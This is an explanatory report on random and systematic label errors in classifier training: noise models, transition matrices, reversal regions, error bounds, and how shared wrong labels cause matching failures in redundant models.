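# Random and Systematic Label Errors and the Shared Mistakes They Cause in Trained Models

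## What random and systematic label errors are

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, for example photographs into "cat" and "dog". Engineers usually build one by collecting examples, labelling each with its class, and running a training procedure that finds a rule for reproducing the labels. In any large collection, some labels are wrong. Random label errors occur by chance, while systematic errors are ones that the people or programs doing the labelling would repeat on similar examples. The difference affects how much wrong labels harm a single classifier. It also matters when engineers run two classifiers side by side so that one can catch the other's mistakes, because two models trained on the same wrong labels may make the same mistakes.

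### Learning from labels

The simplest account of training is empirical risk minimisation, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes as a search. The learner has a set of inputs, each paired with a label, and a family of candidate rules. It picks the rule whose answers differ from the labels on the smallest fraction of examples. A neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can try every setting. In practice, training starts from an arbitrary setting and changes the numbers in small steps that bring the network's answers nearer to the recorded labels.

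This procedure never uses the correct labels. Diochnos therefore distinguishes a rule's risk, which is how often it differs from the correct labels, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it differs from the labels the learner received. Training lowers the disagreement rate, but users care about the risk. Label noise is the difference between the received labels and the correct ones, and without it the two quantities are equal.

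All of this assumes that a correct label exists. That is a safe assumption for a photograph of a dog, but much less safe for a comment that only some readers find offensive. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement and includes a method for assessing whether a task more plausibly has one truth for everybody or a separate truth for each annotator.

### Where wrong labels come from

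Some wrong labels are slips. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists limited memory, decision fatigue, lapses of attention and lack of expertise among the causes.

Other errors come from the input. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded clean images step by step and had a pool of classifiers label the results. In one example, the contrast of a dog photograph is reduced until the fur, snout and ears disappear, leaving a silhouette that looks much like a black cat. In another, visual noise closes the open top of a handwritten 4, so it could plausibly be a 9.

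Bad instructions are a third source of error, even when annotators are careful. According to *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), error rates above 20% probably reflect defects in the guidelines and not negligence, because annotators are supposed to follow the guidelines strictly. A clear but mistaken instruction leads everyone to the same wrong label, while a vague one leaves people to guess. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) links vague guidelines to both more disagreement between annotators and "systematic noise".

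Finally, much labelling is now done without a human looking at the example. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) mentions web scraping, which assembles datasets from search results, and weak supervision, in which experts write labelling rules and a program applies them. In pseudo-labelling, an earlier model labels new data for a later one. Diochnos points out that the earlier model may be biased in some part of its domain and label examples there wrongly more than half the time. Language models also make errors. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used one to extract measurements of crystals from published papers. In a diagnostic run, nearly half of the false entries were the right number stored in the wrong slot.

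### Three kinds of label noise and the transition matrix

Researchers describe label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. The standard tool is the transition matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label. A labelling job with the classes tiger, cheetah, dog and cat would have a four-by-four matrix. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class *i* carries the label *j*, so every row sums to 1. If every label were correct, the diagonal entries would be 1 and the rest would be 0.

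Random flips, also called symmetric noise, are the mildest-looking case. A stray click is the everyday picture. With K classes and a noise rate δ, each label survives with probability 1 − δ and turns into any particular other class with probability δ/(K − 1), whatever the input and whatever its true class. At a rate of 9% with four classes, each wrong label has a 3% chance. (Real stray clicks presumably land on the neighbouring button more often than on a distant one, so even this picture is an idealisation.)

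Under class-conditional noise, the row depends on the true class. Suppose a fifth of all tigers are labeled "cheetah" and every other class is labeled correctly. Which tigers are mislabeled is random. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) states that all samples of a class are equally likely to receive the same erroneous label. Classes are usually confused with ones they resemble. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a dog, which annotators are more likely to confuse with a cat than with a fish. If all of a class's errors go to one other class, as with the tigers here, the noise is called pair noise.

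With instance-dependent noise, the chance of error can vary within a class. For example, annotators might label every Pomeranian, a small, fluffy breed of dog, as a cat and label all other dogs correctly. A single matrix row for "dog" can't describe this, so *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) uses the matrix only for the first two kinds of noise. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) instead make the matrix a function of the input, T(x), which covers all three kinds.

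| Noise | Input | "tiger" | "cheetah" | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips at 9% | any tiger | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random flips at 9% | any dog | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Class-conditional | any tiger | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Class-conditional | any dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instance-dependent | a Pomeranian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instance-dependent | any other dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

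The matrix also connects what is true of an input to what a learner sees. The probability of recorded label *j* at input *x* is the sum, over all true classes *i*, of the probability that *x* belongs to *i* times the matrix entry:

P(recorded = j | x) = Σᵢ P(true = i | x) · Tᵢⱼ(x)

Suppose a blurred photograph is a tiger with probability 0.7 and a cheetah with probability 0.3. Under the class-conditional noise in the table, such photographs are labeled "tiger" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and "cheetah" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the noise narrows the gap between the two from 0.4 to 0.12.

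A tally by class can hide which kind of noise is present. If Pomeranians make up a tenth of the dog photographs, an auditor who counts labels class by class will find that 10% of dogs carry the label "cat". Class-conditional noise at 10% gives exactly the same count. To tell the two apart the auditor has to look at which dogs went wrong. A real collection shows how messy this gets. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) reports that many images labelled "leopard" in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, clearly show tigers and black panthers, although the set has a tiger class. (A black panther is a dark-coated leopard or jaguar, so some of these labels are arguably right.)

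The technical literature also uses the abbreviations NCAR, NAR and NNAR, for labels that are noisy completely at random, at random, and not at random. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* matches them to the three kinds above, in that order. Diochnos instead puts stochastic instance-dependent noise under NAR and keeps NNAR for corruption that an adversary chooses. He warns that no version of the scheme is universally accepted.

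### Two senses of "systematic"

The word "systematic" has no settled meaning either. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces class-conditional noise to "systematic confusion between classes", which makes any lopsided row of the matrix systematic. Manoj and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They treat random errors as independent of one another, so these end up in the minority as readings of the same quantity accumulate, whereas a systematic error repeats and can become the majority. The mislabelled tigers are systematic errors in the first sense, but in the second sense only if the same tigers, or similar ones, would be labelled as cheetahs again.

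Papers also differ on whether errors caused by ambiguity are random or systematic. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* classes errors from ambiguous tasks as systematic because they are largely unavoidable whoever does the annotating. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ambiguity in the text among the causes of random error, which pushes labels in no consistent direction. Each description fits some inputs. Annotators may split evenly over one blurred photograph, while nearly all of them mistake a dog for a cat in another.

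In the rest of this report, a systematic label error is a wrong label that the same labelling process would tend to give again to similar inputs. If the dataset were labelled a second time, with the same instructions and the same sort of annotators, the stray click would disappear and another would turn up somewhere else, but the Pomeranians would all be labelled as cats again. Of the two blurred photographs, only the one that nearly everyone misreads has a systematic error, although both may belong to a dataset with instance-dependent noise. Instance-dependent noise and systematic error overlap heavily but are not the same, because a hard input may be more likely to be mislabelled and still receive the correct label most of the time.

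Class-conditional noise falls between random and systematic error, because the affected class is fixed but chance determines which of its examples are mislabeled. If the labeling were repeated, a fifth of the tigers would again be labeled "cheetah", but it would be a different fifth. This can happen when one annotator in five uses the wrong key for tigers and the photographs are assigned to annotators at random. That annotator's errors are completely systematic, but in the pooled data they look like random errors within one class. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* separates such cases statistically by splitting the variation in labels into a part due to the item, a part due to the annotator and a residual. Once more than half of all tigers are labeled "cheetah", a rerun would tend to give any tiger the same wrong label, so the error is systematic by the definition above.

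### Redundant channels and the failures they share

When one component is not reliable enough, engineers often install two or more that do the same job, called redundant channels, and compare their outputs. For example, a car might use two image classifiers to identify the object ahead, and brake if their answers differ. With three channels, the car can use the majority answer.

Suppose two models classify a pedestrian. If one outputs "cyclist" and the other "signpost", both are wrong, which is a joint failure, but comparing the outputs still shows that there is an error. If both output "signpost", the joint failure is also a matching failure. Comparing the outputs doesn't reveal the error, and in a vote of three these two models would outvote a third that was right. In a task with only two classes, every joint failure is a matching failure because there is only one wrong answer. How often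 joint failures happen depends on each model's error rate and on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

Safety engineers use similar terms. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of the standard ISO 26262, defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause, and a common mode failure as the special case in which they fail in the same way. One of its examples is a system with two temperature sensors that switches to a safe state when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. In a common mode failure, both sensors are wrong but their readings still differ by less than 5 °C, so the system does not switch. Matching failure is the same idea for classifiers, except that the ISO terms require a shared cause, while joint and matching failure describe only the outcome and so include coincidences. When two models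 have learned from the same wrong labels, those labels are an obvious candidate for a shared cause.

### The same words in functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a thermal sensor that cuts the power to a motor before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation would protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both standards divide failures into random and systematic ones, but these words have different meanings there than they do for label errors.

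Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, reproduces the clauses defining random and systematic failures from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. The listed causes include human error in specifying or designing a system. According to a note to the clause, every failure in a safety-related system is either random or systematic. The practical reason for the distinction is that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy from how components wear out, but cannot do so for systematic failures.

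The wording differs somewhat between standards. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines the failure as one that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* quotes ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability calculations, which extends random failure to people and includes errors from inattention, stress or tiredness. By that wording, an annotator's stray click is a random failure of the annotator, but the fault it leaves in a model has to be classified separately.

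A trained model is software, which does not wear out. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that IEC 61508 counts all software failures as systematic because a program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input. Chance affects only which inputs arrive, which is why failure statistics still make sense for software. Suppose a few stray clicks during labeling cause a model to classify a certain dog as a cat. Once training ends and the model stops changing, it will make that mistake every time it sees the same input, unless it draws its answers at random, as some language models do. Rerunning the model or replacing the processor won't remove the fault, but retraining or otherwise changing the model can. In IEC 61508's terms, random label flips that alter the trained model therefore cause a systematic fault.

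A backup computer that runs a copy of the model protects against a broken chip, but it will mistake the same dogs for cats. A separately trained model might not make those mistakes, depending on what each model learned from its labels.

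## What an ideal learner takes from noisy labels

Real training is limited by both the data and the model. To isolate the effect of the labels, suppose a learner has an unlimited model and unlimited examples from one labelling process. It knows exactly how often each label is recorded for each input, but not which label is correct. Without further knowledge, its best answer for an input is the label that annotators record most often.

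### True and recorded probabilities

Write pᵢ(x) for the probability that input *x* truly belongs to class *i*, and qⱼ(x) for the probability that its recorded label is *j*. The sum that gave the recorded labels of a blurred tiger photograph works for any input, and all K sums fit into one line:

q(x) = T(x)ᵀ p(x)

The raised T stands for the transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of the transition matrix. The transpose is needed because the probability of a recorded label is a sum down one column of the original matrix, weighted by the probabilities of the true labels.

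Statisticians call the rule that always picks the class with the largest p the Bayes classifier. No rule makes fewer mistakes. If a photograph shows a tiger with probability 0.7, "tiger" is the best answer but is still wrong three times in ten. The ideal learner with noisy labels picks the class with the largest q instead. Where the two choices coincide, the noise does no harm. The inputs where they differ form the reversal region, where the most probable recorded label is not the input's most probable class. The Pomeranians that annotators always call cats are in this region, but a tiger that annotators get wrong four times in ten is not, because "tiger" is still its most probable label.

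How the errors are distributed matters more than how many there are. When every input has one certain class, errors reverse an input only if a single wrong label outnumbers the right one. This takes just over half of the input's labels if all the errors name the same class. A dataset with 10% wrong labels can therefore have a reversal region covering nearly 20% of its inputs, or none if the errors are spread evenly. Oyen and colleagues derive that errors do the most damage when they fall on the clearest inputs and name the most likely wrong class. On synthetic data, such errors significantly lowered a small neural network's accuracy at noise rates of only 10% and 20%.

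### Why random flips leave the right label on top

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of random flips with two classes, called the Classification Noise Process. Its example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and report a verdict, but they occasionally miss contraband or catch an ordinary traveller because someone else hid contraband in the traveller's luggage. Each verdict is wrong with the same probability δ, independently of the others.

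Suppose the official tries out a rule whose true error rate is r. The rule disagrees with a verdict when the rule is wrong and the verdict is right, which has probability r(1 − δ), or when the rule is right and the verdict is wrong, which has probability (1 − r)δ. Together these give

disagreement = δ + (1 − 2δ) r

With 30% of verdicts wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, a rule with a 10% error rate disagrees with 34%, and a rule with a 20% error rate disagrees with 38%. All three look worse than they are, but their ranking stays the same. The official can therefore choose the rule with the fewest disagreements without finding out which verdicts were wrong. Diochnos points out that the ranking holds even when none of the available rules is perfect. When half the verdicts are wrong (δ = 1/2), every rule disagrees with half of them, so the official can't learn anything from them.

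A learner needs more examples when labels are noisier, though the noise makes no difference if it has unlimited data. Noise at rate δ shrinks the observed gap between a perfect rule and a rule with error r from r to (1 − 2δ)r, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. Diochnos proves a guarantee in which the number of examples grows as 1/(1 − 2δ)². Angluin and Laird's official wants an error rate below 20% with 98% confidence. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives about 900 inspections when at most 10% of verdicts are wrong and about 14,400 when up to 40% are.

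With more than two classes, label *j* appears either because the true class is *j* and the label survived, or because the true class is another one and the label flipped to *j*:

qⱼ = (1 − δ) pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ) δ/(K − 1) = δ/(K − 1) + [1 − Kδ/(K − 1)] pⱼ

Every class gets the same constant and the same multiplier, so the classes keep their order as long as the multiplier is positive, which holds when δ < (K − 1)/K. That limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are random flips, a clear photograph of a dog gets the label "dog" 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels 8.9% of the time, so "dog" is still more than twice as likely as any other label.

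This tolerance depends on the errors being spread over several wrong classes. If they are spread evenly over *s* wrong classes, each receives δ/s of the labels, and the right label of a clear input is the most common only while 1 − δ is greater than δ/s. The error rate δ must therefore stay below s/(s + 1), which Oyen and colleagues call the tipping point. It is 67% for two wrong classes and 50% when all the errors go to one, even if the task has a thousand classes.

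Zhu and colleagues identified exactly which noise is harmless. For the right answer to remain the most probable whatever the true probabilities are, the wrong labels must be spread evenly over all the other classes, and their total rate must stay below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The rate may vary from input to input. If every input clearly belongs to one class, a weaker condition called diagonal dominance is enough, which requires the right label to be more probable than any other single label. Class-conditional noise often meets only the weaker condition, and then the damage falls on ambiguous inputs.

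### How one-sided errors move the decision threshold

Suppose doctors label scans as positive (tumour) or negative (no tumour), and they miss 30% of tumours but never report one that isn't there. A scan that shows a tumour with probability p then has a positive label with probability 0.7p. The ideal learner answers "positive" when 0.7p is above 0.5, which requires p to be above about 0.71. With correct labels, the threshold would be 0.5.

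Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general formula. If annotators record a share ρ₊ of positives as negative and a share ρ₋ of negatives as positive, and the two shares add up to less than 1, the threshold moves to

(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Scans with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.71 therefore form a reversal region. Clear scans fall outside it, since a scan that certainly shows a tumour still gets a positive label 70% of the time. Within the region, the harm grows with the true probability. At 0.51 the learner is wrong 51% of the time, while the best possible answer would be wrong 49% of the time, which hardly matters. At 0.70 it is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. The total loss of accuracy depends on how many scans fall in the region, and would be very small for a task with almost none.

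The reversal region would vanish if the doctors made more errors by also reporting tumours in 30% of the healthy scans, because the formula would then give 0.2/0.4 = 0.50 (though a learner with limited data would need more scans). In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) derived the exact condition under which the right answer remains the most probable label. With two classes, the harm comes from the difference between the two flip rates, and inputs with a true probability near 1/2 tolerate only a small difference. If the two rates are equal at each input and below 1/2, there is no reversal region, even if some inputs are much noisier than others.

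Much of the earlier theory missed this effect because it assumed that every input has one certain class. Combined with diagonal dominance, that assumption leaves the reversal region empty by definition. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, dropped it and divided the inputs into those where the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers agree and those where they differ. They proved that, with unlimited data, a learner that knows the transition matrix is more accurate than one that ignores the noise only on the inputs where the two classifiers differ. (Finite networks can lose even that gain by memorising their labels.)

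### Relative signal strength

Whether an input is in the reversal region is a yes-or-no matter, but some inputs outside it are much closer to being reversed than others. Zhu and colleagues measure this with relative signal strength. For each class, they take how far it trails the leading class in the recorded probabilities and divide by how far it trails the leading class in the true probabilities. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios:

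M(x) = minⱼ [maxᵢ qᵢ(x) − qⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ pᵢ(x) − pⱼ(x)]

A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite, which keeps the leading class from being compared with itself.

In their three-class example, an input certainly belongs to class 2, so the true class probabilities are (0, 1, 0), while the recorded label probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The gap between class 2 and class 1 is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in the recorded probabilities and 1 in the true ones, a ratio of 0.3. For class 3 the ratio is 0.5. The signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3, because class 1 is the wrong class with the recorded probability closest to that of class 2.

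Now let the recorded probabilities be (0, 0, 1). Class 3 has the highest recorded probability, so its gap to the highest is 0, while its true probability is 1 below that of class 2. The ratio of the two gaps is 0. The ratio is also 0 at every other input in the reversal region, because the wrong class with the highest recorded probability always has a numerator of 0. Everywhere else, leaving ties aside, the signal strength is positive.

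Random flips shrink every gap by the same factor, so the signal strength is 1 − Kδ/(K − 1) at every input. With two classes this is 1 − 2δ, the factor in Angluin and Laird's formula. With one-sided errors, the signal strength varies between inputs. For the doctors who miss 30% of tumours, the values are as follows.

| True probability of a tumour | Probability of a positive label | Most frequent label | Relative signal strength |
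|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | negative | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | negative | 1.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.32 | negative | 3.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | negative (reversed) | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | negative (reversed) | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | positive | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | positive | 0.4 |

Values above 1 occur where the missed tumours make "negative" look more certain than it really is.

General-purpose measures of the distance between probabilities can rank noise differently from relative signal strength. For an input with true probabilities (0.05, 0.70, 0.25), recorded probabilities of (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) are closer by Kullback–Leibler divergence than (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) are. But the second set has a slightly higher relative signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67. It swaps the probabilities of the two less likely classes, which matters little to a classifier that only has to predict the most likely class.

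### What the error bounds say

Zhu and colleagues use signal strength to bound how well any learner can do. They consider all labelling problems in which at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs has a signal strength above some value κ. Error here means excess error, the amount by which a learner's error rate exceeds that of the Bayes classifier for the true labels. With n training examples, every learning method faces some problem in this group on which its expected excess error is at least

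ε(K − 1)/K + a term of order (1/κ)·√(1/n)

The upper bound is for the simplest method, which chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements and makes no allowance for noise. On every problem in the group, its expected excess error is at most

ε + a term of order (1/κ)·√(V/n), leaving out logarithmic factors

V measures how flexible the family of rules is. More data shrinks the second term of each bound, so it can offset a weak signal. Half the signal strength requires about four times the data. The first term doesn't depend on n.

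The first terms differ because the learner in the lower bound is told where the labels are useless and can guess at random there, which is right 1/K of the time. A learner that ignores the noise doesn't know where those inputs are and may get all of them wrong. With ten classes and ε = 4%, the two terms are 3.6% and 4%. With two classes they are 2% and 4%, so "nearly matching" is less accurate.

Ignoring the noise is nearly optimal. Where the signal is positive, the most frequent recorded label is the right answer, so a learner that correctly predicts that label gains nothing from treating the noise specially. In the reversal region, special treatment could help, but the learner can't tell from the noisy labels where that region is or what the right answers are.

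To prove the lower bound, Zhu and colleagues construct an input that makes up a share ε of the data and always carries the label "class 1", whatever its true class. The true class could be any of K classes, and the dataset would be the same in each case, so any answer a learner gives for this input is wrong in all but one of them. The Pomeranians are an example. A dataset ten times larger contains ten times as many Pomeranians labelled "cat", and accurate annotators would produce the same dataset if those animals really were cats.

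An older theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which Diochnos retells, uses the same device. It concerns an adversary who can replace whole examples, inputs included. This adversary can make an error rate below 10% unattainable by tampering with only 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, of the examples. The adversary replaces them all with one kind of input, which makes up a tenth of the honest data, and labels them so that this input appears equally often with each label. Two different rules then fit equally well, however much data there is. An adversary is much weaker if it can only flip labels and gets the chance to flip each one with a probability below 1/2. Diochnos shows that if a perfect rule is available, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements then needs no more data than under random flips.

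The term ε covers both the reversal region and inputs with a weak signal, although a learner with enough data would eventually get the weak-signal inputs right. Zhu and colleagues therefore prove another version in which the permanent part of the bound covers only the reversal region, but the rest of the error can fall more slowly. If the true probabilities of the scans are spread evenly around 0.71, the bound on the remaining error shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times the data.

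Zhu and colleagues estimated the size of the reversal region for CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong. The researchers trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, and used their outputs as estimates of p and q. The reversal region contained at most about 4% of the photographs. A 40% error rate could have reversed almost 80% of clear inputs if the errors had been concentrated, so these annotators' mistakes were mostly scattered. The estimate is rough, since a simple classifier would smooth over a small pocket of reversed photographs, and the researchers present it as a conjecture. It is consistent with their finding that the classifier trained on the noisy labels, with no allowance for noise, got 95.7% of test photographs right.

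### What the bounds assume

The upper bound assumes that the family of rules includes the noisy Bayes classifier, which always names the most frequent recorded label. Without this assumption, noise can make a learner choose a worse rule even where there is no reversal region. Suppose a learner has only two rules. Rule A is wrong on 10% of inputs. Rule B is wrong on a separate 15%, and annotators flip 40% of the labels there and none elsewhere. Rule A disagrees with the labels on its own 10% and on the flipped 6%, a total of 16%. Rule B disagrees only with the unflipped labels among the inputs it gets wrong, a total of 9%. The learner therefore picks rule B, the worse one. Purely random flips can't cause this, because they preserve the ranking of the rules.

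The bound also assumes a learner that minimises its disagreements with the labels, and some common methods do something else. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping clouds of points, one holding 90% of the data, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. The lowest possible error rate was 7.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the closest training examples, approached that figure as the data grew, and so did a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it draws a straight line between the classes using their average positions, spread and sizes, all of which the flips distort. The best boundary was still the same straight line, but the method put its line in the wrong place. Its error rate with unlimited data works out at about 8.6%. Cannings and colleagues proved that random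 flips usually have this effect on linear discriminant analysis unless the two classes are equally common.

### Information that escapes the bounds

The bounds apply to learners that have only the noisy examples. A learner that also knows the doctors miss 30% of tumours can remove the reversal region by answering "positive" whenever the probability of a positive label exceeds 0.35, which corresponds to a 0.50 probability of a tumour. Natarajan and colleagues prove that known noise rates always allow such a correction when the noise is class-conditional and the two rates add up to less than 1.

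The learner can't work out the error rates from the noisy labels alone. Suppose the probability of a positive label never exceeds 0.7. Perhaps the probability of a tumour reaches 1 for some scans, but the doctors miss 30% of tumours. Or perhaps the doctors make no mistakes, and the probability of a tumour never exceeds 0.7. Both cases produce the same data, but the cut-off should be 0.35 in the first and 0.50 in the second. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states more generally that even class-conditional noise rates can't be identified without further structural assumptions.

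One such assumption is that the data include anchor points, inputs that certainly belong to a known class. In the scan example, this would identify 0.35 as the answer. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates the matrix from noisy examples alone, assuming that the noise is class-conditional and that members of a class receive its label more often than members of any other class do. For instance-dependent noise, the matrix may differ at every input, and Feng and colleagues describe the identification problem as generally ill-posed without strong assumptions.

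A small set of expert-checked labels can also help correct for label errors. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* uses such a set to estimate the flip rates, input by input if necessary, and then corrects the classification threshold for them. Its guarantees require the two flip rates to add up to less than 1 at every input. This condition does not hold for the Pomeranians. If annotators call every fluffy little animal a cat, the flip rate is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, so the rates add up to 1 and the recorded label is the same whichever animal is in the picture. Only expert labels for such animals, or an assumption about which animals are alike, can help in this case.

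Resemblance between inputs can help a learner correct systematic label errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews recent theory on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, and reports that the student inherits the teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction. Suppose again that Pomeranians make up a tenth of the dogs and are labeled "cat". A learner that cannot separate them from other dogs has to give all dogs the same label. Since 90% of the dogs are labeled "dog", it classifies the Pomeranians correctly. A more flexible learner can tell the breed apart, and with enough data it will learn to call Pomeranians cats.

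## How networks average out random flips, and when they memorise them

An ideal learner knows how often annotators record each label for each input. A real network usually gets one label per input, and that label may be wrong. It can still learn the right answer because it uses the same weights, or adjustable numbers, for every input, so training on one example also changes its answers for similar inputs. If most of those inputs have the right label, they have more effect than the few that don't. But a large network can eventually fit every wrong label too, and it then tends to make the same kinds of errors on new inputs.

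### Why random wrong labels cancel

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the change to the weights that would most quickly raise the probability of that example's label. It then moves the weights slightly along the average of these changes. A dog photograph labelled "dog" pushes the network towards answering "dog" for similar photographs. If the label is randomly flipped, the same photograph might push towards "cat", "ship" or any other class. Averaged together, the pushes towards many different wrong classes largely cancel, while the pushes towards "dog" add up.

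Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how many random labels networks can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled examples and, for each one, added a number of examples with labels drawn at random from all the classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added up to 100. At that level, out of every 101 labels for a handwritten 7, about 11 are "7" and about 10 are each of the other nine digits. A small convolutional network, a type designed for images, still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. With 10 random labels per correct one, a 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the ratio was 5 to 1, and the right class was among an 18-layer network's five best guesses 70% of the time. Simpler models were less accurate, and a perceptron, which has no hidden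 layers, reached only 40% on MNIST with 100 random labels per correct one.

Rolnick and colleagues offer cancellation as "one possible explanation" and checked it by varying the batch size. In a small batch the random pushes cancel only roughly, so larger batches should help, and accuracy did hold up better as the batch grew from 32 to 256 examples. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect. With m classes, and ŷₖ for the probability the network gives to class k, training minimises

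−log ŷ(right class) − (α/m) · Σₖ log ŷₖ

The first term is smallest when the network is certain of the right class, and the second is smallest when it gives every class the same probability. Random labels therefore make the network less confident without favouring any wrong answer. At α = 100 on MNIST, the best possible output gives the right digit a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%. Networks trained on this formula did not become less accurate as α rose.

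Because real batches are finite, a network needs more data when its labels are noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the randomly labelled digits, the totals were about 22,000 and 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The theory of relative signal strength predicts a similar increase, by a factor of about 21. In that theory, the data requirement grows with the inverse square of the signal strength, which for this noise is 1/(1 + α) and falls from 1/11 to 1/51.

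The researchers reused images, so a single picture could appear a hundred times with conflicting labels. This made averaging easier, because no network can reproduce all of those labels. The researchers therefore ran a check on MNIST with a different image for every noisy label, and the results were essentially identical.

They also tested uneven noise. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, about a seventh of the labels for each digit were right. They gradually made one wrong digit more common than the others, until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two digits were almost equally common. It made little difference whether the favoured wrong digit was one that networks easily confuse with the right one, as might happen with human annotators, or an unrelated one. In all these tests the noise was at most class-conditional,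 and no wrong label ever outnumbered the right one.

### A vote among nearby training examples

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) compares a trained network to a nearest-neighbour vote among the K training examples most similar to a new input. When the researchers replaced 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with labels drawn from all ten classes, about 73% of dog photographs kept the label "dog" and about 3% received each other label. The trained network's output probabilities for a typical dog photograph were close to those proportions, which supports the comparison. Since the network predicts the class with the highest probability, it is wrong only where a wrong label is the most common one among those K examples.

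For a vote of K neighbours, the chance of a right answer can be calculated. Suppose each neighbour independently carries label j with probability qⱼ, and nⱼ of the K neighbours turn out to carry it. If class i is correct, the probability that it wins is

Q = Σ [K! / (n₁! n₂! … n_L!)] · q₁^n₁ · q₂^n₂ · … · q_L^n_L

where L is the number of classes and the sum covers every split of the votes in which nᵢ is larger than all the other counts. With two classes and 20% random flips, a vote of 15 fails only if at least 8 of the neighbours have the wrong label. The probability of that is

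Σ (n = 8 to 15) [15! / (n! (15 − n)!)] · 0.2ⁿ · 0.8¹⁵⁻ⁿ ≈ 0.0042

or about 0.4%. A single neighbour is wrong 20% of the time.

| Neighbours voting | Wrong answers at 20% flips | Wrong answers at 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 21.3% |
| 101 | practically 0 | about 2% |

(These figures assume that all the neighbours truly belong to the same class as the new input.)

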